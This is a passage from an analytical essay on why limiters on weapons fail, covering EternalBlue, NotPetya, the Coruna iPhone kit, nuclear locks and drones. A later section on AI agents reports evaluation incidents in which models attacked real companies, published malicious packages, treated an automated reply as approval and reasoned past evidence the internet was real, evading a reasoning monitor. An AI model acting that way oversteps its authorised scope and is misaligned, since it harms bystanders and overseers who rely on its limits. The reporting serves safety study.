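|---|---|---|
| An idea | Reaching isolated networks by USB stick | Nothing |
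| A technique | Signing programs with stolen certificates | Nothing |
| An exploit | EternalBlue | Only the versions of the software it works on |
| A whole tool | The Coruna iPhone kit | Checks in the code, until somebody edits them |

A patch that repairs the flaw changes the target instead of the weapon, so it stops every copy of the exploit, whoever owns it.

### EternalBlue and NotPetya

The US National Security Agency (NSA) used EternalBlue, a Windows exploit, for more than five years. *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a May 2017 Washington Post report in the Daily Herald, quotes a former employee who compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". Early versions often crashed the target computer, so the NSA required a senior supervisor to approve each target, a strict limit that existed only in the agency's procedures.

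In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. The agency warned Microsoft about the flaw that its EternalBlue exploit used, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, in a form the Daily Herald report describes as usable even by a novice. WannaCry's developers added code that made it spread by itself, which the NSA had never intended, and released the worm in May.

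NotPetya followed on 27 June. It entered through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. The attackers had taken over the program's update service, so customers received NotPetya along with their updates. It made the data on their computers unreadable and displayed a ransom demand, but paying didn't bring the data back.

NotPetya entered through M.E.Doc, so its first victims were organisations that did business in Ukraine. Some were branches of foreign companies, and nothing in NotPetya kept it from spreading beyond their Ukrainian offices. It moved through company networks using two leaked NSA exploits, one of them EternalBlue, and passwords it collected from infected machines. Rovner (2017), in *Are Cyber Weapons Too Dangerous to Use?*, contrasts NotPetya, which had no target checks, with Stuxnet, whose checks protected machines that the worm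 reached by accident.

NotPetya cost the shipping company Maersk alone $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), which also cites an ESET estimate that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, later put the worldwide total at more than $10 billion. The two estimates probably measure different things. If Ukraine had suffered 80% of a $10 billion loss, it would have lost $8 billion, or about 7% of its economic output for the year. ESET can detect infections on its customers' computers but can't see their financial losses, so its 80% is more plausible as a share of infections. The infections abroad would then have been fewer but much more expensive.

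In February 2018 the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for the NotPetya cyberattack, and Moscow denied responsibility, according to the BBC's *UK and US blame Russia for 'malicious' NotPetya cyber-attack*. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" in a statement carried in The Japan Times' *White House joins U.K. blaming Russia reckless NotPetya cyberattack* (2018). It isn't known whether the attackers wanted the damage abroad or didn't care about it.

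EternalBlue's share of the damage is also unknown. The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017) linked NotPetya to EternalBlue on the day of the attack, but NotPetya also spread using stolen passwords, which worked on patched machines. One unpatched computer that held an administrator's password could expose an otherwise up-to-date network. Without EternalBlue, NotPetya would still have spread, though probably more slowly and to fewer networks.

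### Capture without a leak

Other states had copies of NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. In 2021 Check Point Research reported that the Chinese group APT31 had copied an exploit from the Equation Group, which is widely believed to be part of the NSA. The exploit gave an intruder already on a Windows machine full control of it. The original dated from 2013 and the copy from 2014. Check Point suggested that APT31 might have captured the original during an American operation against a Chinese target, or on a third party's network that APT31 was also watching.

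Symantec described a similar case in 2019. Another Chinese group, Buckeye, had used variants of Equation Group tools since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers released the originals. Symantec thought Buckeye might have recorded network traffic during an American attack and rebuilt the tools from it.

An exploit that its owner uses often is likely to be captured eventually. If each use has a probability *c* of giving somebody a copy, and the uses are independent, then after *n* uses:

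probability of at least one capture = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

If each use has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the exploit, the chance that it has been exposed is about 10% after 100 uses, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000. Requiring a supervisor to approve each target kept the number of uses small, so it protected the secrecy of EternalBlue as well as bystanders.

### Three owners of one iPhone kit

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows a whole tool through three users in one year. Coruna is a kit of 23 exploits that can take over iPhones running iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. In February 2025, Google captured parts of it from a highly targeted operation by a surveillance company's customer. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group placed it on many hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only selected iPhone users in one area. By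 the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China had put it on fake financial websites, where it attacked visitors with iPhones regardless of their location.

The kit still contained checks when the criminals used it. It checked that the device was a real iPhone and identified its model and iOS version, because each exploit works only on certain versions. It also quit if Lockdown Mode, Apple's extra protection against spyware, was on. These checks helped the exploits work or, probably, avoid detection, so criminals had good reason to keep them. The operators had set the limits on whom to attack by choosing the websites and the visitors, and those limits disappeared when the operators changed.

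The payload also changed, so even a perfect target check in the first owner's payload would not have protected anyone from the third owner. Google found comments in native English in the exploits, but the program that the exploits installed for the criminals wrote its log messages in Chinese and stole cryptocurrency.

The iPhone exploit kit Coruna may have begun as an American government tool, but this is unconfirmed. Two former employees of the US contractor L3Harris anonymously told TechCrunch that the company's hacking division had developed at least part of the kit (quoted in Schneier, *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, 2026). The security company iVerify found similarities to earlier tools linked to the US government, according to The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026). Google names no developer and says it is unclear how the kit changed hands.

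A separate court case shows that such tools can change hands through insider theft. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026) describes how Peter Williams stole eight exploit components from his employer over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. The company had meant to sell them only to the US government and select allies. Williams signed contracts that promised him further payments for supporting the software after the sale. The announcement doesn't mention Coruna.

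Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a newer set of iPhone exploits that spread in the same way as Coruna. Surveillance companies and suspected state groups used it against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine, and Google found three different payloads. Two users' versions left a marker in the browser and checked for it, apparently to avoid attacking the same visitor twice. The suspected Russian group's version left the marker but didn't check for it. A Russian comment beside the code suggests that whoever adapted it wasn't sure whether the marker was still needed. A limiter can therefore stop working in a copied program without anyone deciding to remove it.

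### What the first attacker can do

One proposed remedy is environmental keying, which has kept Gauss's payload secret by encrypting it with a key derived from data on the target's machine. But the target has that data, and a state that has just been attacked is among the most likely to reuse the software. Keying also doesn't hide the exploit, which has to get the program onto the machine before the program can collect the data for its key.

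A second remedy protects the exploit. The attacker first sends a small loader, which uses the exploit to get in, fetches the payload and deletes itself. Investigators who later examine the machine find the payload but not the exploit. A defender who records network traffic may still have a copy of the loader. The method also depends on a connection to the attacker's server, so it wouldn't suit an isolated plant like Natanz.

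Neither method helps against an insider like Williams, who had access to the tools before anyone used them. The third remedy does help, because the attacker tells the software's maker about the flaw after the operation, and the resulting patch protects people from every copy of the exploit.

| Remedy | If somebody captures a copy on the target | If somebody steals it from the developer | Cost to the attacker |
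|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed payload | Hides the payload from everyone except the target | No help | Exact intelligence and more false stops |
| Loader that deletes itself | Usually hides the exploit | No help | A connection to the target |
| Disclosure after use | Protects machines with the patch | Protects machines with the patch | The exploit, against all targets that install the patch |

Disclosing flaws is the most effective remedy, but it also requires the government to give up the most capability. The Daily Herald report quotes Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, as saying that disclosing every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Keith Alexander, a former director, said that the government already reported about 90% of the flaws it found. That percentage is a poor measure of the risk, because the flaw that EternalBlue exploited was among the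 other 10%.

Theft can expose a secret flaw even when others are unlikely to discover it themselves. Schneier (2017), in *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools*, counts five serious Windows flaws in the April 2017 release that Microsoft hadn't known about when the tools were stolen, presumably in 2012 or 2013. Others found only one of them independently. Microsoft patched the other four, including the one behind EternalBlue, after the NSA reported them in early 2017. The NSA was right that others were unlikely to discover those four, but the Shadow Brokers didn't have to because they had the NSA's tools.

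The patch also came more than three years after the tools left the NSA's control, if the presumed theft date is right. Computer owners then had about two months to install it before WannaCry and over three before NotPetya, but many didn't. Apple patched one of the main flaws that the Coruna kit exploits on 22 January 2024, but criminals were still using the kit nearly two years later against people who hadn't updated their phones.

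### Aitel's objections

Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, dismissed most of these worries in *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons* (July 2016). He was criticising a draft by Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin that warned of reuse and suggested disclosure. Aitel argued that history showed reuse was "not a real risk", because nobody had turned Stuxnet's code into a second Stuxnet and he saw no harm from the publication of source code from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. He also argued that cyber tools are whole systems, so a copy of the code isn't enough to use them.

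The Shadow Brokers began publishing the following month, and NotPetya came within a year. Aitel's second example was already weak when he wrote, because criminals had adopted exploits from the Hacking Team leak within days in July 2015. He was right that an elaborate payload like Stuxnet's is hard to reuse, and there is still no public evidence that anyone has done so. But NotPetya's developers needed only the exploit and added their own payload. Coruna is even stronger evidence against his argument, because its second user received a working system.

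Aitel also objected that the draft put spying tools and attack tools in the same category. The distinction matters in law, but it offers little protection when others reuse the tools. EternalBlue was a tool for gathering intelligence, but its next users destroyed data with it. Coruna was used first for surveillance and later for theft.

Most of the skill and target knowledge that a cyber weapon requires goes into making it precise. Stuxnet's developers needed the layout of Natanz because they wanted to sabotage only its centrifuges. Someone who reuses the code and doesn't mind hitting unrelated targets can skip that work, so an indiscriminate copy takes less effort than the original.

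Aitel's doubts about disclosure have held up better. He cited Stuxnet as evidence that publishing a flaw doesn't make people safe. Kaspersky reported in 2017 that almost a quarter of its users who encountered any exploit in 2016 had encountered one for a flaw Stuxnet used, which Microsoft had patched six years earlier. Disclosure still has some use, because machines with the patch were safe from that exploit, but it can't take an exploit away from people who already have it.

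Rovner doubts that such incidents do lasting harm. He and the computer scientist Tyler Moore found that people, companies and governments hardly changed how they used the internet after Stuxnet or after Edward Snowden's revelations about the NSA. They measured confidence in the internet, so their result does not rule out very large losses for particular victims.

### Locks with a physical part

Hardware can make a limiter harder to leave out. A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries in June 1962 to prevent unauthorised use. Later models stop accepting codes after a limited number of wrong attempts. If a lock has a million possible codes and allows ten attempts, a thief has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the code.

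A limit on wrong guesses is much weaker in software. A thief who can copy a program, including its count of wrong attempts, can make 100,000 copies and try ten different codes on each. The nuclear lock can limit guesses because the thief has only one warhead. It is also deep inside the weapon, where replacing it should require much of the skill needed to build a new weapon. As far as is publicly known, no one has stolen an American nuclear weapon, so the locks have never been tested by a real theft. They also wouldn't stop a thief from reusing the plutonium.

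Shoulder-launched anti-aircraft missiles are much easier to steal. In the 1980s the United States gave Afghan fighters about 2,000 Stingers, and in the 1990s the CIA spent millions of dollars trying to buy back the ones that remained. In 2003 the G8 governments agreed to examine launch controls to prevent unauthorised use of new missiles. Proposed controls include codes that expire and satellite receivers that allow firing only in a certain region.

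A soldier has only seconds to fire at a low-flying aircraft, so a code would have to unlock the missile in advance, for perhaps 30 days at a time. A thief could then use it for at most 30 days, but a unit that was cut off for longer would lose its air defence. A regional lock, like any geofence, would be vulnerable to jamming and spoofing. Neither lock would affect the older missiles already in circulation. GAO estimated in 2004 that 500,000 to 750,000 shoulder-launched missiles existed worldwide.

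Locks offer even less protection for cheap drones than for nuclear weapons, where they protect the part that is hardest to replace. Designers can encrypt a drone's storage with a key held in one of its chips, so that a captor can't read the software or copy it to another aircraft. The computers from Zaporizhzhia lacked this protection. Encryption mainly protects the first owner's secrets, though. The computer is one of the easiest parts of a cheap drone to replace, so a captor who wants the aircraft can install another for a few hundred dollars, then load an open-source recognition program such as YOLOv5 and train it on new targets.

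A captor may not need the original aircraft if it can copy the airframe, and a limiter in the original's computer would not affect the copy. Iran built its own drones after studying the RQ-170 it captured in 2011, and in February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that the Israeli military said was a copy.

SpaceX could cut off Russia's Starlink terminals because they depended on its network. No supplier has such control over a drone that uses a downloaded recognition model and its own camera, because that drone can find its target without contacting anyone.

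## Limits on AI agents that choose their own steps

A drone with a recognition model can select its own target, but its designers have fixed the few actions it can take on the way, such as flying, searching and diving. An AI agent also chooses its own steps. It consists of a language model connected to tools, usually including a command line. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. The operator supplies a goal, and the agent may work towards it for many hours.

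### Why nobody can list an agent's actions in advance

Analysts could work out what Stuxnet would do to a controller because its developers had written each action into the code. A program with ten yes-or-no checks and no loops has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths through it, and a tester could try them all. An agent that picks one of 20 commands at each of ten steps has 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences. Real agents can also write new code, so they have far more than 20 options at each step. Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI models, reports that agents free to write code or run any command are more likely to take offensive actions.

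A limiter for an AI agent has to cover everything the agent does, because almost any command could do damage on the wrong machine. Apart from its back door, Stuxnet's harmful code was in a known place, so its developers could put a target check in front of it. The back door, like an agent, allowed actions that nobody could list in advance, but a person had to choose each one.

### Boundaries in words and boundaries in the network

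The operator can state the boundary as an instruction, such as "attack only these three servers", or enforce it with something the agent doesn't control. A firewall can block traffic to every address except those of the three servers. Login credentials can expire after an hour, like the permission in a dead-man switch.

When the limiter is an instruction to the model, the model carries out all three steps itself: reading the situation, comparing it with the boundary and deciding whether to stop. It does this while also looking for a way to finish the task. An enemy may have written much of the text that the model reads on the machines it explores, so a false notice could make it stop when it should continue, or continue when it should stop. A firewall's rules stay the same whatever the model reads.

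An enforced boundary is also much easier to test. To show by trials alone that an agent leaves its scope in no more than 1 run in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 clean runs, the same number as for mines and rockets. At ten hours a run, that is about 3.4 years of machine time, and the trials must be repeated for each new version of the model. To test a firewall, an engineer tries to reach forbidden addresses from the agent's machine. Each attempt takes seconds, but someone has to think of every route.

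A firewall can still enforce the wrong boundary. It filters by network address, which is a poor guide to who owns the machine a program has reached. It can also be too coarse, since many agents need to download tools from sites where they could post material or contact strangers.

### Nineteen actions on the live internet

Without an enforced boundary, AI agents can act against real targets, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven different models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking activity. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real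 people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but said that in several cases harm was avoided narrowly and only because people were vigilant.

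The 21% is not a stable error rate. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used material it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't finish the task within its scope. The prompt doesn't explain all of the behaviour, because AISI also saw it in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

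According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. The software developer Simon Willison called the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given the open network and the missing classifiers. Willison is right that an outside limit was missing, and AISI accepts much of the blame. It had judged this set-up acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. Because the prompt didn't cover internet use, the incident is weak evidence that agents disobey clear instructions, and better evidence that people who write instructions don't foresee what an agent will try. People who try to list an agent's actions face the same difficulty.

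Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. AISI has since begun adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test. AISI concludes in its report that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

### When the people set the wrong scope

Two days after AISI discovered its incident, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were doing exercises, built by Irregular, that required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between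 the two companies.

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and four runs attacked the real company. In another, a malicious package that the model published ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a very similar case at Irregular, in which OpenAI's models broke into a real website that shared a fictional company's name.

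Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs. The incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. That fraction is a poor measure of how well the models keep to a boundary, because in most of the runs they may never have faced a choice about attacking a real system. The fraction is also too low, because the search missed some transcripts. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

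People had erred by leaving open a network they thought was closed and by giving the models no limits on where to look for the hidden text. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently taken real systems for part of the exercise. It withdrew that conclusion in a later assessment and now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

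The later conclusion rests on better evidence. Anthropic reran the models from points in the original transcripts and changed what they could see. When the environment looked more real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A second model, used for internal research, had originally stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 had originally recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was in scope. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

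Clearer instructions would therefore have helped more with Opus 4.7, whose stored boundary was wrong, than with Mythos 5, where the comparison itself was unreliable. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

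Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. An outside check can also fail if it relies on the agent's own account. Anthropic tested monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning after a run. The software missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it, too, to treat the environment as simulated.

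Combining the two kinds of boundary helps, but a faulty firewall affects every run in its environment, so breaches cluster there. Suppose an agent oversteps in 21% of runs when nothing stops it, and 1 test environment in 50 has a faulty firewall. The average risk is 0.21 × 0.02, or about 0.4% per run. With 100 runs in each environment, all of the roughly 21 breaches would occur in the faulty one, and one check of it beforehand would prevent them. Anthropic's four runs against the same company fit this pattern of clustered breaches.

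### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI's next test kept the agents away from real systems. On 28 September 2026 AISI published results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, again with the cyber classifiers off. The test looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others will install. Nobody had asked the agents for such an attack, and its targets were out of scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried such an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

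Those percentages depend on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. If two models each tried in 40% of runs, but one succeeded in 73% of its attempts and the other in 16%, they would score about 29% and 6%. AISI says Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often, so greater skill is probably only part of the explanation. GPT-5.5's score of zero may partly reflect a lack of ability.

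AISI then tried clearer instructions that limited the scope to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. This is more direct evidence against relying on instructions than the July incident, because the wording no longer had a gap. The attacks were only occasional, though, which suggests that the clearer wording helped.

Astra often requested permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. This was a hybrid control with no human operator to answer the requests. A safer design would treat an automated reply as a refusal, although this would cause a false stop whenever the operator is away.

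The test's main weakness is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* also reports that the model had received a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. The 29.2% rate therefore applies when the model has been told of earlier failures and the filters are off. The rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

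That may explain why OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about the same model. OpenAI claims Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and "staying within its authorized scope". OpenAI's evidence includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its programming agent. One model could overstep less often than another in everyday programming but more often in a difficult hacking exercise. AISI's result is more relevant to a cyber weapon, whose target will usually resist.

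The same month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. OpenAI evidently considered the problem serious enough to delay the release. Without a failure rate, readers cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 was worse than GPT-6 or OpenAI had raised its standard.

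GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI said it released the model with stricter safeguards against higher-risk cyber requests. Such safeguards restrict what users can obtain from the model, but a state with its own copy or special access could run it without them, as AISI does.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 without internet access. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the model completed the institute's hardest simulated attack in all 12 runs. A configuration error had given it more access inside the simulated network than AISI intended. So even after the July incident, and with internet access cut off as an outer boundary, people still set an inner boundary incorrectly.

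All of these cases come from developers and evaluators measuring what models can do, and none involved a state weapon in the field. They can show that a capable agent sometimes leaves its scope without anyone wanting it to, but not how often a military agent with its own training, instructions and network controls would do so.

### Agents in real attacks

States and criminals have already used AI agents against real targets. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations. Investigators estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work (Knutsson, *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine*). The operators set the scope by choosing the targets and approving major decisions, and the agent worked with little supervision between approvals.

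ARTEX, an open-source program that coordinates several agents, made this kind of operation widely available when it was released in July 2026. Its developer said it was only for authorised security testing. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* describes how the operator enters a target and an objective, the agents decide the steps, and a dashboard lets the operator watch and intervene. The target is therefore an instruction, and the dashboard is an active control that works only if somebody is paying attention. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to the FBI warning reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

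Both states and criminals have used ARTEX. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that Storm-0940, a group aligned with China, used it to try to enter more than 2,250 customer environments through one software supplier and compromised at least 162. It isn't known whether any agents went beyond what their operators wanted. Attackers who want as many victims as possible have little reason to count or report false continues.

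ARTEX relies on an outside language model, so the model's supplier could limit it by cutting off the operator's account, but the operator can then switch to another supplier. The FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese models, partly because these had no observable guardrails when the operator presented the work as security testing. Amazon found that some attackers also used stolen keys to get access, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies remained available.

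In both cases the agent sent its commands from outside the victim's network. An operator could enforce a boundary by passing every command through a relay that accepts only listed targets, and could stop the attack by switching the relay off. No publicly known state or criminal payload appears to carry a complete agent inside it. The closest is LAMEHUG, a spying program that Ukraine's computer emergency response team described in July 2025 and linked, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military group APT28. It sent fixed requests to a language model hosted online and ran the commands that came back. Analysts could read the requests, and the hosting service could have cut off the replies.

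Size has probably discouraged attackers from putting the model in the payload. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes, about 32,000 times as much as Stuxnet, and it needs a powerful computer to run at a useful speed. But an attacker targeting an isolated plant like Natanz would have to include the model, because an agent there couldn't contact one outside. Neither the operator nor a supplier could then stop the agent, and its only limits would be its instructions and whatever fixed code its designers had put around the model.

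## Why operators loosen limiters and what the rules ask

The operator of a weapon decides how strict its limiter is, whether the weapon is a mine or an AI agent running inside an isolated plant. Strict limiters make some missions fail, so operators always have a reason to loosen them.

### What a limiter costs and who pays

Suppose that a successful mission is worth 100 points to the operator. In 2% of missions the weapon leaves its scope, and each time it does 1,000 points of harm unless a limiter stops it. The operator bears a share *s* of that harm, for example through compensation, lost allies or casualties among its own troops. Bystanders bear the rest. If *a* is the limiter's rate of false stops and *b* its rate of false continues, the operator gains by keeping the limiter when:

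s × 0.02 × (1 − b) × 1,000 > a × 0.98 × 100

The left side is the harm the limiter prevents, counted only as far as the operator would have borne it. The right side is the value of the missions lost to false stops. With the independent checks from the first section (5% false stops and 10% false continues each), the averages per mission are:

| Rule for letting the weapon act | Value lost to false stops | Harm prevented | Operator keeps the limiter if it bears more than |
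|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 4.9 | 18.0 | 27% |
| All three must pass | 14.0 | 20.0 | 70% |
| At least two of three must pass | 0.7 | 19.4 | 4% |

The strict rule prevents 20 points of harm but otherwise leaves the operator 14 points worse off. An operator who bears half the harm gains only 10 points from the rule and so drops it, even though the limiter is worth keeping when harm to bystanders is also counted.

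The same operator would keep a single check, and in this example that is better for everyone. The strict rule's two extra checks lose another 9.1 points and prevent only another 2.0 points of harm. Even for an operator who bore all the harm, the extra checks would be worthwhile only if each out-of-scope mission did at least about 4,600 points of harm. So a commander who loosens a very strict limiter is not necessarily reckless.

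An enemy can change the result by causing false stops. If jamming raises the false-stop rate to 50%, the operator loses 49 points a mission by using the limiter, which is more than all the harm the limiter could prevent. Even an operator that cared about bystanders as much as its own troops would then switch it off.

Operators also have to guess these numbers, and their experience misleads them. In 50 missions, the strict rule produces about seven false stops and prevents about one out-of-scope attack. All eight look to the commander like a weapon that failed to strike. If he concludes that weapons leave their scope in 1% of missions instead of 2%, the limiter no longer seems worthwhile, even if he counts all the harm.

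Several earlier cases fit the model. Morris adopted his one-in-seven rule to avoid false stops, and the harm fell on other people's computers. Stuxnet's developers gave later versions more ways to spread, while strangers did most of the cleanup. Jamming made radio-controlled drones so unreliable that both sides in Ukraine turned to last-mile autonomy. The criminals who took over the Coruna iPhone kit bore none of the harm, and the checks they kept served their own interests. In the other direction, the RAF accepted a slower way of using Brimstone in campaigns where hitting a school bus would have been a disaster for Britain as well as for the children.

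The model doesn't explain the break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations, where a misunderstanding left internet access open and nobody had weighed the consequences. Its fit with the other cases is weak evidence for it, because the operators didn't publish their estimates and one can choose *s* afterwards to match almost any decision.

### Why some operators want tighter limits

Operators bear more of the harm from an attack when its effects can spread back to them. In 2003 the US government considered a cyberattack to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts before the invasion of Iraq. It dropped the plan because officials feared the effects would spread through banks in the Middle East, Europe and the United States, as John Markoff and Thom Shanker reported in the New York Times in 2009.

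Friendly losses also give operators a strong motive to tighten limits. In March 2003 a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down an RAF Tornado and killed both crew members. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) says Patriot units then kept their launchers on standby so that the system couldn't fire automatically. Less than two weeks later, a battery that had returned its launchers to ready shot down a US Navy jet and killed the pilot. The standby limit was a procedure, so one order was enough to lift it.

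Secrecy can justify a limiter even when the operator cares little about bystanders. An operator that bears 30% of the harm saves only 6 points a mission under the strict rule and loses 14. If one out-of-scope mission in four exposes a secret programme worth 2,000 points, the rule saves another 0.02 × 0.25 × 2,000 = 10 points a mission. The total saving of 16 points then exceeds the loss. Stuxnet's operators faced this risk, since the worm's wide spread helped to expose it.

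Fear of prosecution is a weaker motive in cyber operations. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but American courts can't try them while they stay in Russia.

Britain's National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive cyber operations, committed itself in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) to operations that are accountable, precise and calibrated. This includes assessing their likely effects beforehand and considering the risk of escalation. The force has practical as well as legal reasons for restraint. It keeps its work covert and sometimes doesn't want its targets to realise that a cyber operation caused their problems, so a program that turned up on thousands of unrelated computers would undermine that secrecy. The document contains no error rates and few details of individual operations, so it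 is good evidence of what the force wants to achieve but not of how well its limiters work.

*Responsible Cyber Offense* (2021), by Perri Adams, Dave Aitel, George Perkovich and JD Work, proposed standards that any state could adopt without a treaty. Under these standards, operators would test their tools before use, restrain automated attacks and avoid leaving back doors that criminals could enter. It contrasted the SolarWinds operation with the Chinese group Hafnium's attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers in early 2021. The SolarWinds attackers disabled their back door on many networks they had no interest in, while the Exchange attacks left simple back doors on a very large number of servers, where other intruders could use them.

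Five years earlier, Aitel had dismissed the risk that cyber weapons would be reused. Back doors are a narrower worry, and a careful operator can do more about them. The proposal's weakness is that it appeals mostly to states that already have something to lose, since a state that wants to disrupt a whole economy gains nothing from restrained automation.

### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) sets the main US rules for autonomous weapons. Testing and training must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. If jamming cuts off contact with the operator, the weapon can only end the engagement.

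The directive sets no maximum failure rate, unlike the mine standards of Amended Protocol II, so officials decide how much confidence is enough. The directive also exempts mines and cyberspace capabilities. A program like Stuxnet would need a legal review under other US rules, but it wouldn't have to meet the directive's requirements on time and area.

Many new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. A drone that only attacks targets selected by an operator can avoid this review if it won't select new targets when it loses contact. Last-mile autonomy can meet that condition as long as the software keeps following the pilot's target, but a drone that searches for a similar vehicle when smoke hides the first one doesn't meet it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal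 review.

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, called the directive an inadequate response to the risks and noted that it didn't radically change the original 2012 policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the latest update to January 2023. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. In July, Just Security described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one.

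The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but it also tells the armed forces to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast. Pentagon targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 also points towards looser control. It says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The two statements are compatible, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine concerns future warfare.

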